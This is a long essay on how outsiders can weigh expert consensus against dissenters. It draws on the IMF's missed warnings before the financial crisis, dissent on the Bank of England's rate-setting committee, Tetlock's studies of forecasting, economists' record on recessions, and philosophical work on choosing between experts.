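The IMF's best-known internal dissenter was its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan. In August 2005 Rajan, who already had a senior position and a professorship in Chicago to go back to, warned a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could make countries more vulnerable, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its programme of work. The explanation evaluators heard most often was that colleagues had thought the danger improbable, though some people blamed a turf war over who should speak about finance. In this case the IMF had a dissenter but lacked colleagues who thought the warning was right, or whose job was to check it.

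### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Studies of scientific revolutions have found little evidence that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than novices do. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a related idea on ordinary progress in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by topic to find 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

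After a star's death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, while the number of their papers in the bottom half barely changed.

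In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that award American government grants for health research, and another three edited journals, so few could have used such positions to block their critics. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a star. The growth was larger where the star had been more eminent. It seemed smaller where the star's surviving collaborators held influential positions or formed a tight-knit group, though many of these differences could be due to chance.

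If this is right, a dominant scientist affects a subfield partly by discouraging people from joining it. A poll of the subfield during that scientist's lifetime would leave out the people who stayed away, so the result could be misleading even if everyone who answered was honest and felt no pressure.

For an outsider deciding whom to believe, the study's main weakness is that it counts papers and citations, which don't show what researchers believed or whether they were right. The newcomers used newer ideas from elsewhere to work on the subfield's usual questions, and mostly did not overturn what its specialists believed. Their total output did not rise, so they were probably writing fewer papers in other fields. The researchers call the overall effect on society ambiguous and warn that other sciences may work differently. The co-authors' output fell steeply, which suggests that their ties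 to the star had helped them do research, whether or not those ties limited their independence.

### Insiders and outsiders at the Bank of England

A committee of nine sets the Bank of England's interest rate. Five are officials of the Bank, and four are external members whom the government appoints for fixed terms. Each has one vote, and the Bank publishes the votes, so researchers can compare how insiders and outsiders vote on the same decision.

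The external members dissent more than the insiders. The economist Kristin Forbes, a former external member, counted the votes, as reported in the New Statesman. In the committee's first 16 years, about 10% of votes went against the majority, and a third of those came from insiders. Since insiders held five of the nine seats, that is roughly 6% of insiders' votes and 15% of external members' votes. From 2014 dissent fell to 3% of votes, and at the time of Forbes's count no insider had dissented since 2013. Andy Haldane, the Bank's chief economist, ended that run in June 2018 by voting for an immediate interest rate rise, as Robinson and Satchi report in *Haldane Joins BOE MPC Dissent; New QE Guidance*.

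Pressure on insiders could explain the gap, but so could the choice of external members, since a government that looks for fresh voices may appoint people with stronger views. Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes (2013), in *Inferring hawks and doves from voting records*, used the votes to estimate which interest rates each member tended to favour. Insiders were mostly near the centre, and members with pronounced leanings were generally external. *Decade of dissent*, a study of the committee's first ten years, found that members' career backgrounds had a negligible effect on how often they dissented. Differences between individuals mattered more, and the study concluded that dividing the committee into insiders and outsiders is too simple.

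In *Delayed Doves*, Hansen and McMahon found that external members at first vote much like insiders, but after a year begin to vote for substantially lower rates. This shift is harder to explain by who gets appointed, because the researchers allowed for lasting differences between members, such as some always preferring low rates. *Delayed Doves* also concludes that concern for their careers could not explain the change, which counts against the guess that newcomers are intimidated at first and then gain confidence.

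All of these studies infer a lot from small differences. VoxEU's *How central banks set interest rates* argues that the votes alone give no evidence of meaningful disagreement between policymakers. The voting record doesn't show when a member argues for a different policy and then votes with the majority.

### Are the less connected also more accurate?

Someone choosing whom to believe needs to know who is right more often, not who dissents more often. A doctor who rejected every colleague's diagnosis would dissent more than anyone else in the hospital, but few patients would want to be treated by that doctor.

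The Bank of England provides a rare direct comparison of insiders and external members, and it favours the insiders. *How Experts Decide* uses a statistical model of the votes to separate members' general preferences for higher or lower rates from their readings of the economy, and estimates that insiders' readings are more precise. Pooling members' judgments improved decisions, though committees gained little from growing beyond five members. The study found no evidence that external members helped by moderating the insiders' preferences. Its main weakness is that the researchers inferred precision from voting patterns rather than by checking each vote against later inflation. Tony Yates, who spent two decades at the Bank, still told the New Statesman that the committee needs more external economists.

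There is a case for including some external members on a committee. Hansen and McMahon (2010), in *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, reasoned that a member with private information should vote more often against what market economists expect. By this measure, external members knew things that insiders did not. This can be true even if outsiders read the economy less accurately overall. In that case, their votes would be worth adding to the insiders' votes, but that is no reason to believe the outsiders when the two groups disagree.

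External members may also disagree with one another. When the committee raised its rate by half a percentage point in December 2022, two external members voted for no change and another voted for a rise of three-quarters of a point, according to MNI's *Internal MPC Members Deliver 50bps Hike*. Someone who had decided to trust the external members would not have known whether the rise was too large or too small.

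The best evidence for dissenters comes from stock analysts. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, sorted earnings forecasts into bold ones and ones that followed the herd. The bold forecasts were more accurate, and they came more often from analysts with a good record, long experience, a large employer and few industries to cover. These analysts were successful insiders who could disagree at little risk to their careers, so the finding supports listening to well-informed specialists who are secure enough to speak freely. It offers little evidence about specialists who have no ties at all. Analysts also get quick feedback, so it is unclear whether boldness is as good a sign of accuracy in fields where answers come slowly.

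The financial crisis fits this pattern to some extent. The evaluators asked national officials who had seen the danger, and the officials most often named William White and Nouriel Roubini. White was a senior official at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Rajan was at the IMF, and Roubini was a professor in New York. IMF staff remarked that most of the people the report credited with foresight were economists with doctorates from American and British universities, much like themselves. So it was possible to see the danger from inside the profession, and even from inside official institutions.

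Outsiders also usually have less information. IMF staff complained that supervisors would not share data on large banks and that staff could not see which banks were exposed to one another. An independent critic would have seen even less. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office doubted that the lack of data was decisive, because staff had ignored or misread much of the data they did have. In April 2008 the IMF estimated, without any additional access to data, that losses might reach $1 trillion. So before the crisis, an outsider who read the public figures well could have done better than an insider who did not. Where private data matter more, independence does little to make up for not having them.

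### Dissenters have careers too

Hansen and McMahon used a quasi-natural experiment, a change in circumstances that works somewhat like a controlled trial, to test whether the hope of another term affects how the Bank of England's external members vote. They found that these members may exaggerate their expertise to win reappointment. If voting against conventional wisdom makes a member look well informed, even one with no special knowledge has a reason to do it, and career pressure then produces dissent that contains no information.

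Employers can also reward dissent that suits them. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make favourable career moves. When analysts covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Investors would have been wrong to take such an analyst's disagreement with the consensus as a sign of independence.

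Commentators outside any hierarchy depend on readers, donors or clients, and a bold forecast that comes true can make them famous. Suppose a commentator thinks there is a 20% chance of a recession next year, while everyone else predicts growth. Being right alone adds 10 points to their career, being right with everyone else adds 1, being wrong alone subtracts 1, and being wrong with everyone else changes nothing. Predicting a recession then earns 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, while predicting growth earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The commentator therefore gains more by predicting a recession, even though they think one probably won't happen.

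Now suppose a junior analyst with the same opinion could lose their job, and with it 5 points, for being wrong alone. Predicting a recession would then earn 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, or −2 points on average, so the analyst predicts growth. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same ambition can make one forecaster conform and another dissent, without either forecast revealing what its author really thinks.

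The commentator's strategy also distorts which dissenters people remember. After a crash, people look for those who predicted it, not those who predicted crashes that never came. The IMF itself, for example, warned for much of 2004 to 2007 of a disorderly fall in the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. IMF staff worried that rewarding more warnings would mainly produce more false alarms. Rajan's warning was better because it described the danger as improbable but very costly, and a year or two without a crash would not have refuted that.

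Dissenters can also be loyal to one another. Someone in a small school of thought may get their friends, invitations and most of their readers through it. They could lose more by changing their mind than a tenured professor would by disagreeing with the head of department.

### The charge of groupthink

Any dissenter can accuse the majority of groupthink. Bill Mitchell, an economist who advocates modern monetary theory, accused Japanese academic economists of it in November 2025. The theory holds that a government that issues its own currency cannot run out of it, so inflation and the supply of workers and materials limit its spending, and the size of the deficit does not matter in itself.

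Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted to judge the government's budget balance, excluding interest payments on debt, over several years instead of every year. In a panel of 50 Japanese economists, 54% disagreed that such flexibility was appropriate. When the organisers weighted the answers by each economist's confidence, the share rose to 62%. Mitchell, in *Panel of Japanese economists mired in erroneous mainstream constructions and logic*, called this "destructive Groupthink". Mitchell noted that opponents were much more confident than supporters, that nobody strongly agreed, and that no respondent argued that Japan needs continuing deficits.

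All of this fits groupthink, but it fits just as well if the panelists judged separately and had good reasons to oppose the change. They were also far from unanimous, since 46% did not oppose it. High confidence is no better as a sign of groupthink, because the economists on the Chicago panel who most strongly blamed the Bank of Japan for deflation were also very confident, and they were dissenting from a central bank.

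Mitchell had already accused respondents to a University of Chicago survey of groupthink in 2019, when the survey asked about modern monetary theory. Mitchell also objected that the two questions did not describe anything the theory says. This objection is more useful than the charge of groupthink because readers can compare the questions with the theory's own texts.

The IMF's evaluators used groupthink to explain a failure everyone already knew about. Mitchell uses it as a reason to think the Japanese economists are wrong, which is the point in dispute. Mitchell also had a public position to defend, having argued earlier that month at a symposium in Japan's parliament building that the government should ignore the budget balance. The post's better argument is that economists have repeatedly predicted disaster from Japanese deficits and been wrong. Anyone can check that against the record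 without first deciding who is thinking independently.

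## How can one tell whether a field has real expertise?

Even a profession free of groupthink may know little about the questions it is asked, and its customers do not always mind. During the Second World War, Kenneth Arrow, a young statistician who later won a Nobel Prize, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. They answered that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning. The writer Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tell the story in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Demand for forecasts can keep credentialed specialists employed even if none of them is an expert, so outsiders need other evidence of expertise.

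### How experience turns into skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert judgment. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it, with good results. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's judgment.

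On their account, skilled judgment is a kind of recognition. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Such skill develops only if the situation contains learnable regularities and the person gets enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

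A stock trader gets plenty of feedback but lacks regularities to learn from, because other traders quickly correct mistakes in share prices. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he infected the patients with his unwashed hands.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing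 fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed like this, so an outsider should ask whether specialists are good at the question at hand, rather than whether their field is good overall.

How sure a specialist sounds is a poor guide to whether a field has real expertise. People feel confident when the pieces of a story fit together, and weak, repetitive evidence fits together very well. This applies equally to a committee and to a lone dissenter with an elegant theory.

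### Chess, the weather and world politics

Chess meets both conditions almost perfectly. The rules never change, and a player learns the result within hours. By one estimate, masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces over about a decade of serious play. They nearly always beat recreational players, so even a spectator who doesn't know the rules can tell from the results who is good.

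Weather forecasters work with a much messier system, but they make explicit predictions and learn the next day whether they were right. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that their temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, and that accuracy differed far more between tasks than between forecasters. They are less successful with hail, and they are good only at short range. In 2011, Gardner and Tetlock put the limit at about a week. Better models can extend it, but some limit will remain. This limit may explain why the army's month-long forecasts failed, regardless of who made them.

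Long-range political prediction meets neither condition. Each government falls or survives in circumstances that never quite recur, and an analyst who predicts where a country will be in ten years may have changed jobs before anyone can check the prediction. Kahneman and Klein ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

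### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock spent about twenty years checking predictions of this kind and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 specialists, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) puts their average experience at more than 12 years. The specialists made about 29,000 predictions. Some accounts give 82,361 because they count each probability separately, and a typical question asked for three. For example, a participant might have to divide the probability among growth below 1.75%, growth between 1.75% and 3.25%, and growth above 3.25%.

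The experts in Tetlock's study did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. They did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than formal statistical models. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them, though knowing more made them more confident.

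In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, mostly of clinical psychologists, and found that basic statistical formulas predicted better than people in almost every one. A later experiment suggests a reason. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. They used no information the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same diagnosis for the same test results, while people are often inconsistent.

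Tetlock's specialists did far better than Berkeley undergraduates but had trouble beating well-informed laypeople. Gardner and Tetlock say that knowledge stops adding much accuracy at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that the extra value of doctorates and professorships is "disconcertingly close to zero". If an expert is someone measurably better than an informed layperson, most of Tetlock's specialists were not experts on the questions he asked.

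Some experts predicted better than others, and their style of thinking mattered more than their credentials or politics. Tetlock called people who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs", and people who combined many smaller ideas and often changed their minds "foxes". Foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they shifted their beliefs by about 59% of the amount their own earlier odds implied, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. According to a review quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, the experts whom the media quoted most were the least reliable, perhaps because producers prefer guests who sound certain.

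Tetlock's study was in some ways hard on experts. Caplan, who has written much about how economists' beliefs differ from other people's, admitted in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) that the study could look like a refutation of his own work. He objected that the questions were difficult and came with sensible answers to choose from. Nobody could predict that an economy would grow by a million per cent, so random guessing looked better than it would in ordinary life. This is a fair defence against the comparison with guessing, but it doesn't explain why the experts did worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock also had to promise the experts anonymity, so they had little reason to try hard.

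### What forecasting tournaments changed

Starting in 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence agency, paid five research teams to compete at forecasting world events and scored them by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. The team's best method put 86.2% of its daily forecasts on the right side of 50%, and beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

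Training in how to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets. A better way of combining forecasts, which pushed the crowd's average probability further from 50%, added 35%. Pushing the average out makes sense if people hold separate pieces of evidence, as the two doctors with different tests did. The gain from teamwork is some evidence against valuing independence above all, since these forecasters did better when they talked to one another than when they worked apart.

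Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as it would have if they had merely been lucky. So forecasting skill exists even in world politics, and one can find it by scoring people's forecasts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that this changed how to interpret the earlier book's results.

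The tournament doesn't settle how superforecasters compare with specialists, because a crowd of ordinary forecasters can also do well if someone combines their answers cleverly. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters in one passage, but was revised to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts instead. Most of the questions were also about events between a month and a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Success on them is little evidence that someone can forecast events decades away, as many forecasts about AI try to do.

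### How good are economists' forecasts?

Economics belongs at several points on this scale. Its short-range forecasts are decent in an ordinary year. *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* compared a Wall Street Journal survey of economists with the American figures available near the end of 2025. The economists correctly forecast inflation of 2.7%, and their growth forecast of 2% was slightly too low. They expected unemployment of 4.3%, and it was 4.6% in November. They gave a recession a 22% chance, and none came. But an ordinary year is an easy test, because simply predicting more of the same also works well then.

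Recessions are a harder test. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of annual growth with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave them 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The forecasts are the average of private forecasters in each country. The percentages in this table follow from the paper's counts:

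| | Forecast in April of the year before | Forecast in October of the year itself |
|---|---|---|
| Recessions forecast, out of 153 | 5 | 118 |
| False alarms, out of 1,153 | 8 | 33 |
| Years called correctly | 88.1% | 94.8% |
| Years called correctly by always predicting growth | 88.3% | 88.3% |

For forecasts made in April of the previous year, someone who never predicted a recession would have been right slightly more often than the professionals. The professionals' five correct recession forecasts all came after the financial crisis, and some may have been for slumps already under way, such as Greece's, where output fell every year from 2008 to 2013. By October of the recession year, the professionals did much better than someone who never predicted one, but most of the year had already passed.

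These figures make economists look a little worse than they are. A forecaster who thought there was a 30% chance of a recession would usually still publish a positive number for growth, and the table would count that as a miss if the recession happened. Economists' recession predictions also showed some skill, because when the average April forecast predicted a recession, one followed in 5 of 13 cases (38%), compared with about 12% of all years.

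An and colleagues suggest three explanations for missed recessions: forecasters lack the necessary information, they lose more reputation from a false alarm than they gain from a correct one, or they are slow to absorb bad news. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which fear of wrongly predicting a recession can't explain. The researchers take this as some evidence that lack of information was the main problem. But forecasters who disliked standing out would miss booms too, so conformity may also have played a part. Statistical models also perform poorly in recessions, even though career concerns don't affect their forecasts. *Words Matter* (2025) tested two models of American growth, one using the tone of companies' documents and the other using financial conditions, and both made much larger errors in recessions.

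Official forecasters were no better. The IMF's forecasts from the April before missed 147 of the 153 recessions, and their errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of private forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of experts, two equally accurate sources with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.05 independent ones. *IMF Forecasts Evaluation 2014* found little bias in the Fund's forecasts outside recessions and crises, when it predicted too much growth. An outsider can't correct a forecast for this bias without already knowing that a recession is coming.

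Having a different theory doesn't seem to help forecasters much either. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found the Bank of England and outside forecasters about equally accurate, except that the Bank did better on inflation at one horizon under one scoring method. It also cites an older finding that forecasters with different economic theories make similar mistakes. The errors may be similar partly because both the Bank and the outsiders tend to rely on markets' expectations of interest rates. An economist with an unorthodox theory may therefore forecast less independently than the theory suggests.

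Economists sometimes err in the other direction. In late 2022 most of them expected an American recession in 2023, but none came. Star Tribune's *Among economists, humility is in short supply* (2023) cites a poll in which 85% predicted one, and Bloomberg Economics had put the probability at 100%. According to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023), economists reasoned that the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate rises would cause high unemployment, as in the 1970s.

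### Knowing a mechanism and forecasting a total

The economists of 2022 may have been right that higher interest rates reduce spending, but growth also depends on many other things, including government budgets, energy prices and households' savings, which can outweigh the effect of interest rates. Suppose economists know that a rate rise will cut growth by one percentage point, give or take 0.3, while everything else typically moves growth by 2 points in either direction. If these are independent, the typical error of their growth forecast is √(0.3² + 2²), or about 2.02 points. Knowing the rate rise's effect exactly would reduce the error only to 2 points, so economists could understand this mechanism well and still forecast growth badly.

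Mechanisms are also easier to learn, because researchers can compare many cases. Economists can compare housing in cities that limit rents with housing in cities that don't, and they agree unusually closely about the effects. In 2012 about four in five members of the University of Chicago's panel of economists disagreed that rent limits had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing in cities that used them, and almost none agreed. The same panel was more divided about the Bank of Japan.

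Surveys of this kind measure agreement, not accuracy. Economists agreed about as strongly in predicting a 2023 recession as they did about rent limits. Their agreement deserves more trust on questions where they have had many chances to discover their mistakes.

Choosing the best tax rate is harder than understanding either rents or interest rates. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* (Levy and Savulescu, 2020) notes that top rates of income tax range from 57.2% in Sweden to 22% in Singapore, both successful countries. A tax change is a small part of a very complicated system, so its effects are hard to isolate. The right rate also depends on what sort of society people want. But few economists would deny that some rates are too high and others too low, so their agreement still rules out the extremes.

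The distinction between mechanisms and totals can become an excuse, because a specialist whose forecast fails can always say that the mechanism worked but something else interfered. Tetlock's experts made similar excuses, claiming that the event had almost happened or would still happen. Someone who claims to understand only the mechanism should be able to point to evidence of its effect, such as a comparison between similar countries that adopted different policies. The same standard applies to critics of the mainstream.

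### Cognitive islands

Laypeople can judge some experts by their results without understanding their work. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few people can check an aeronautical engineer's equations, but planes rarely crash, so it is reasonable to trust the profession and its licences. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens where no such test exists.

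An outsider can sometimes judge a field indirectly, through a neighbouring field whose results are easier to check. Hardly anyone can assess particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has no test that outsiders can use and no link to another field that has one. In such a field, only people who are already competent can recognise competence. He thinks morality and art are the likeliest examples, and suspects that macroeconomics may be one too. He calls fields such as high finance, which outsiders can check only with great difficulty, "cognitive swamps".

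Some philosophers conclude that expert advice is useless in a field where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, because anyone who could identify good advice wouldn't need it. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between novice and expert. A philosophy student, for example, may notice that an adviser keeps producing arguments that the student hadn't thought of but recognises as better on reflection. The student then has good reason to think the adviser knows more. A complete beginner can't judge the arguments this way.

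The greater danger is what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with slightly bad judgment picks an adviser whose views sound sensible to them. The adviser shares their mistakes and reinforces them, so their judgment is slightly worse when they pick the next one. This can happen to diligent, honest people, and it feels to them like learning. A reader who settles on a dissenting economist because the posts make sense, and then finds other economists through that one, runs this risk.

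Islands also make disputes hard to settle. A libertarian and a progressive may agree on who counts as an economist, but they will trust different economists most, and neither can show the other an outside test.

Outsiders can check macroeconomists' forecasts of next year's growth against government figures, but claims about what would have happened under a different policy are much harder to check. Nobody will ever see how Japan would have fared if the Bank of Japan had eased sooner. The 2013 change of policy was the closest thing to a test, and informed people still disagree about the result.

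### What thin expertise does to the choice

When specialists have a poor record, both the consensus and the dissenters lose authority, because the dissenters trained in the same field and faced the same lack of feedback. Economists' poor record on recessions, for example, lowers the value of every economist's judgment about next year, including the judgment of those who reject the consensus. People often overlook this and conclude from a poor record that they should listen to the dissenters instead.

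Condorcet's arithmetic shows how much each specialist's accuracy matters. Suppose ten independent specialists, each right 60% of the time, agree on an answer that started at even odds. That answer is then about 98% likely to be correct. If each is right only 52% of the time, it is 69% likely.

Three dissenters who are each right 55% of the time, because they are free from senior colleagues' influence, would reduce the probability that the consensus is right to about 55%. If the ten specialists share so much data and training that their agreement is worth only five independent judgments, the dissenters are more likely to be right, also with a probability of about 55%. Whether to favour the majority or the dissenters therefore depends on a guess about independence that nobody can check, and either guess leaves the answer very uncertain. Agreement among two hundred specialists who were each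 right 52% of the time would still be overwhelming evidence if they had all judged independently, but that many independent judgments are hardly possible in a field with so little data.

Where specialists add little, the best starting point is usually how often such things have happened before, rather than even odds for each side. In An and colleagues' data, 12% of years were recessions, so a dissenter's prediction of a recession next year starts with about a 12% chance of being right. Simple rules of this kind did well against Tetlock's experts.

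His results are also evidence against picking one impressive specialist from a weak field. Individual hedgehogs forecast badly, but they erred in different directions, so their average forecast was more accurate than 95% of them and about as good as the foxes' average. An outsider who chose a single hedgehog for having a compelling theory would very probably have done worse than one who averaged them all. A specialist with a long record of scored predictions is a better choice, but the outsider is then relying on that record rather than on the specialist's theory.

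Levy and Savulescu argue that experts often go on disagreeing about a policy because its effects are too small to detect, in which case it matters less who is right. They make an exception for the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, when experts disagreed about a choice that could affect a great many lives. Rare disasters are a similar exception. Their rarity gives specialists little feedback, but it doesn't imply that one would do little harm.

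## How can an outsider tell a good dissenter from a bad one?

Dissenters who turn out to be wrong often look much like those who turn out to be right. Both say that the establishment has ignored the evidence, and both may have doctorates, admirers and an earlier success. An outsider therefore needs signs that are more common among good dissenters, and some idea of how reliable each one is.

### What one good sign is worth

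Suppose 5% of dissents from an expert consensus are right, and that some sign, such as a clear answer to every published criticism, appears in 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 dissents, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The sign appears in 30 of the right ones and 190 of the wrong ones. Of the 220 dissents that have it, only 30 are right, or about 14%.

This sign is useful because it triples the odds that a dissent is right, but wrong dissents are so common that most dissents with this sign are still wrong. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance of being right to 32%, and a third to 59%, but only if the signs were independent, which they seldom are. Someone who writes well will probably both answer critics well and attract admirers, so an outsider who counts these as two signs is partly counting writing skill twice.

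The 5% is an illustration, and the right starting figure varies between disputes. Much of the economics profession already thought the Bank of Japan could have avoided deflation, so an outsider might have started at 40%, and the same sign would have raised that to 67%. Overcoming Bias' *How to be a usually right contrarian* suggests another way to start from a higher figure, by looking for established results in different fields that contradict each other. At least one must be wrong, so someone who disputes one of the two starts with roughly an even chance.

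### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five can help, but a determined dissenter can fake or distort any of them.

A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs of knowledge, because a witness can acquire both through coaching.

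The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can make such judgments about climate science. In one of her examples, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, in which the hind legs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats the claim, and anyone can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist's evidence.

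But the denier could have replied that two of the fossils were reptiles. Anderson accepts that this would have had the form of a proper answer, and a layperson could not have told that it was false. A dissenter who always has such a reply ready will look good in debate. Busy specialists may also ignore a challenge they think is weak, and the dissenter can then claim that nobody could answer it.

Dissenters can make their numbers look impressive by drawing up a list. In a report that Anderson cites, the minority staff of a United States Senate committee announced that more than 700 international scientists dissented from claims of man-made global warming. A reader can't learn much from that figure without knowing how many of the 700 studied the climate and how many climate scientists declined to join them.

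Appraisals by other experts include degrees, posts and prizes. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, because a field certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts that its established members consider basic. Anderson ranks laypeople lowest, scientists in other fields higher, and active researchers and leaders in the field highest. That ranking is sensible for climate science, but less helpful when the complaint is that the field promotes people for agreeing with their elders. Dissenters can also set up their own journals and give one another prizes. Respect from specialists who reject a dissenter's conclusions is harder to arrange, so it is probably better evidence.

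An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily than their competence. If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, the other deserves more trust. Even without a bribe, someone whom defence lawyers regularly hire as a witness has a reputation to keep up in each new trial. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole discipline, because they also affect the colleagues whose agreement seems to confirm its findings. Dissenters emphasise such biases, but they may not mention who pays for their own work.

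Anderson would also have laypeople look for signs of dishonesty or carelessness, such as plagiarism, invented data, misrepresenting opponents, refusing to share data for no good reason, and telling the press about results before telling colleagues. These checks are good for ruling people out, but many honest and careful dissenters are wrong. The checks also take more skill than Anderson suggests, since few schools teach pupils how to find out whether a scientist has withheld data. People who already believe a bad dissenter need the checks most, but may be the least willing to apply them fairly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, doubting that evaluating rival experts reliably gives people better-justified beliefs.

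Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because some successes are nearly impossible by guessing. A doctor who repeatedly picks the right medicine from thousands, or a team that lands a spacecraft on the Moon, must know something. An expert with a proven record can also vouch for others, and has probably passed on some skill to students.

A record of yes-or-no predictions is easier to fake. A reader commenting on Slate Star Codex (2015), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes a well-known scam. A swindler calls 1,000 people and tells half that a share will rise and half that it will fall, then calls back only those who heard the correct prediction and splits them in half again. After eight rounds, about four people have heard eight correct predictions in a row and are ready to hand over their savings.

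The same thing can happen without a swindler. If 1,000 commentators each guess the outcomes of eight close elections, about four will get them all right by luck, and those four will be the ones invited onto television. Lewis credits the philosopher William MacAskill with this point about people famous for being correct contrarians.

### The specialists who looked and agreed

Dissenters can mislead an outsider through luck, but also because the outsider may not hear from experts who studied the same question and agreed with the consensus. Suppose three retired cardiologists reject the standard advice on a drug. Each studied the question alone, and each is right 60% of the time on such questions. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and we leave aside what practising cardiologists think, the three are 77% likely to be right. But if seven other equally reliable retired cardiologists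 also studied the question alone and concluded that the standard advice was sound, the chance that the three dissenters are right falls to 16%.

An outsider is unlikely to hear of the independent specialists who agree with the majority, because a retired specialist who spends a month checking the official advice and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write a book. So before counting three independent dissenters, the outsider should ask how many independent specialists examined the question and agreed with the majority. One way to find out is to ask everyone who left the relevant committee in the past ten years.

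### Does being right once predict being right again?

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, proposed using people's views on one subject to judge their views on another. He supposed that people who reject one official view are more likely to reject others, either because they enjoy doing so or because they reason well. To find those who reason well, he would start from disputed questions whose answers are certain, pick out the people who had answered them correctly, and see what those people believed about open questions. He suggested asking a thousand economists about quantum mechanics and checking whether those with the right answer also differed from the others in their views on the economy.

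On his blog, Alexander called the trait this method looks for a "General Factor of Correctness", and saw several difficulties in testing for it. The test should give no credit for agreeing with a consensus, because otherwise anyone who believes in black holes would score well. The trait might just be intelligence or education, although even Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and the chemist Linus Pauling thought huge doses of vitamin C could cure almost anything. Any link between being right on one question and being right on others might also come entirely from people with very bad judgment. In that case, an outsider could rule out someone who believes in Bigfoot, who is probably wrong about much else, but still couldn't tell which of the remaining dissenters to trust.

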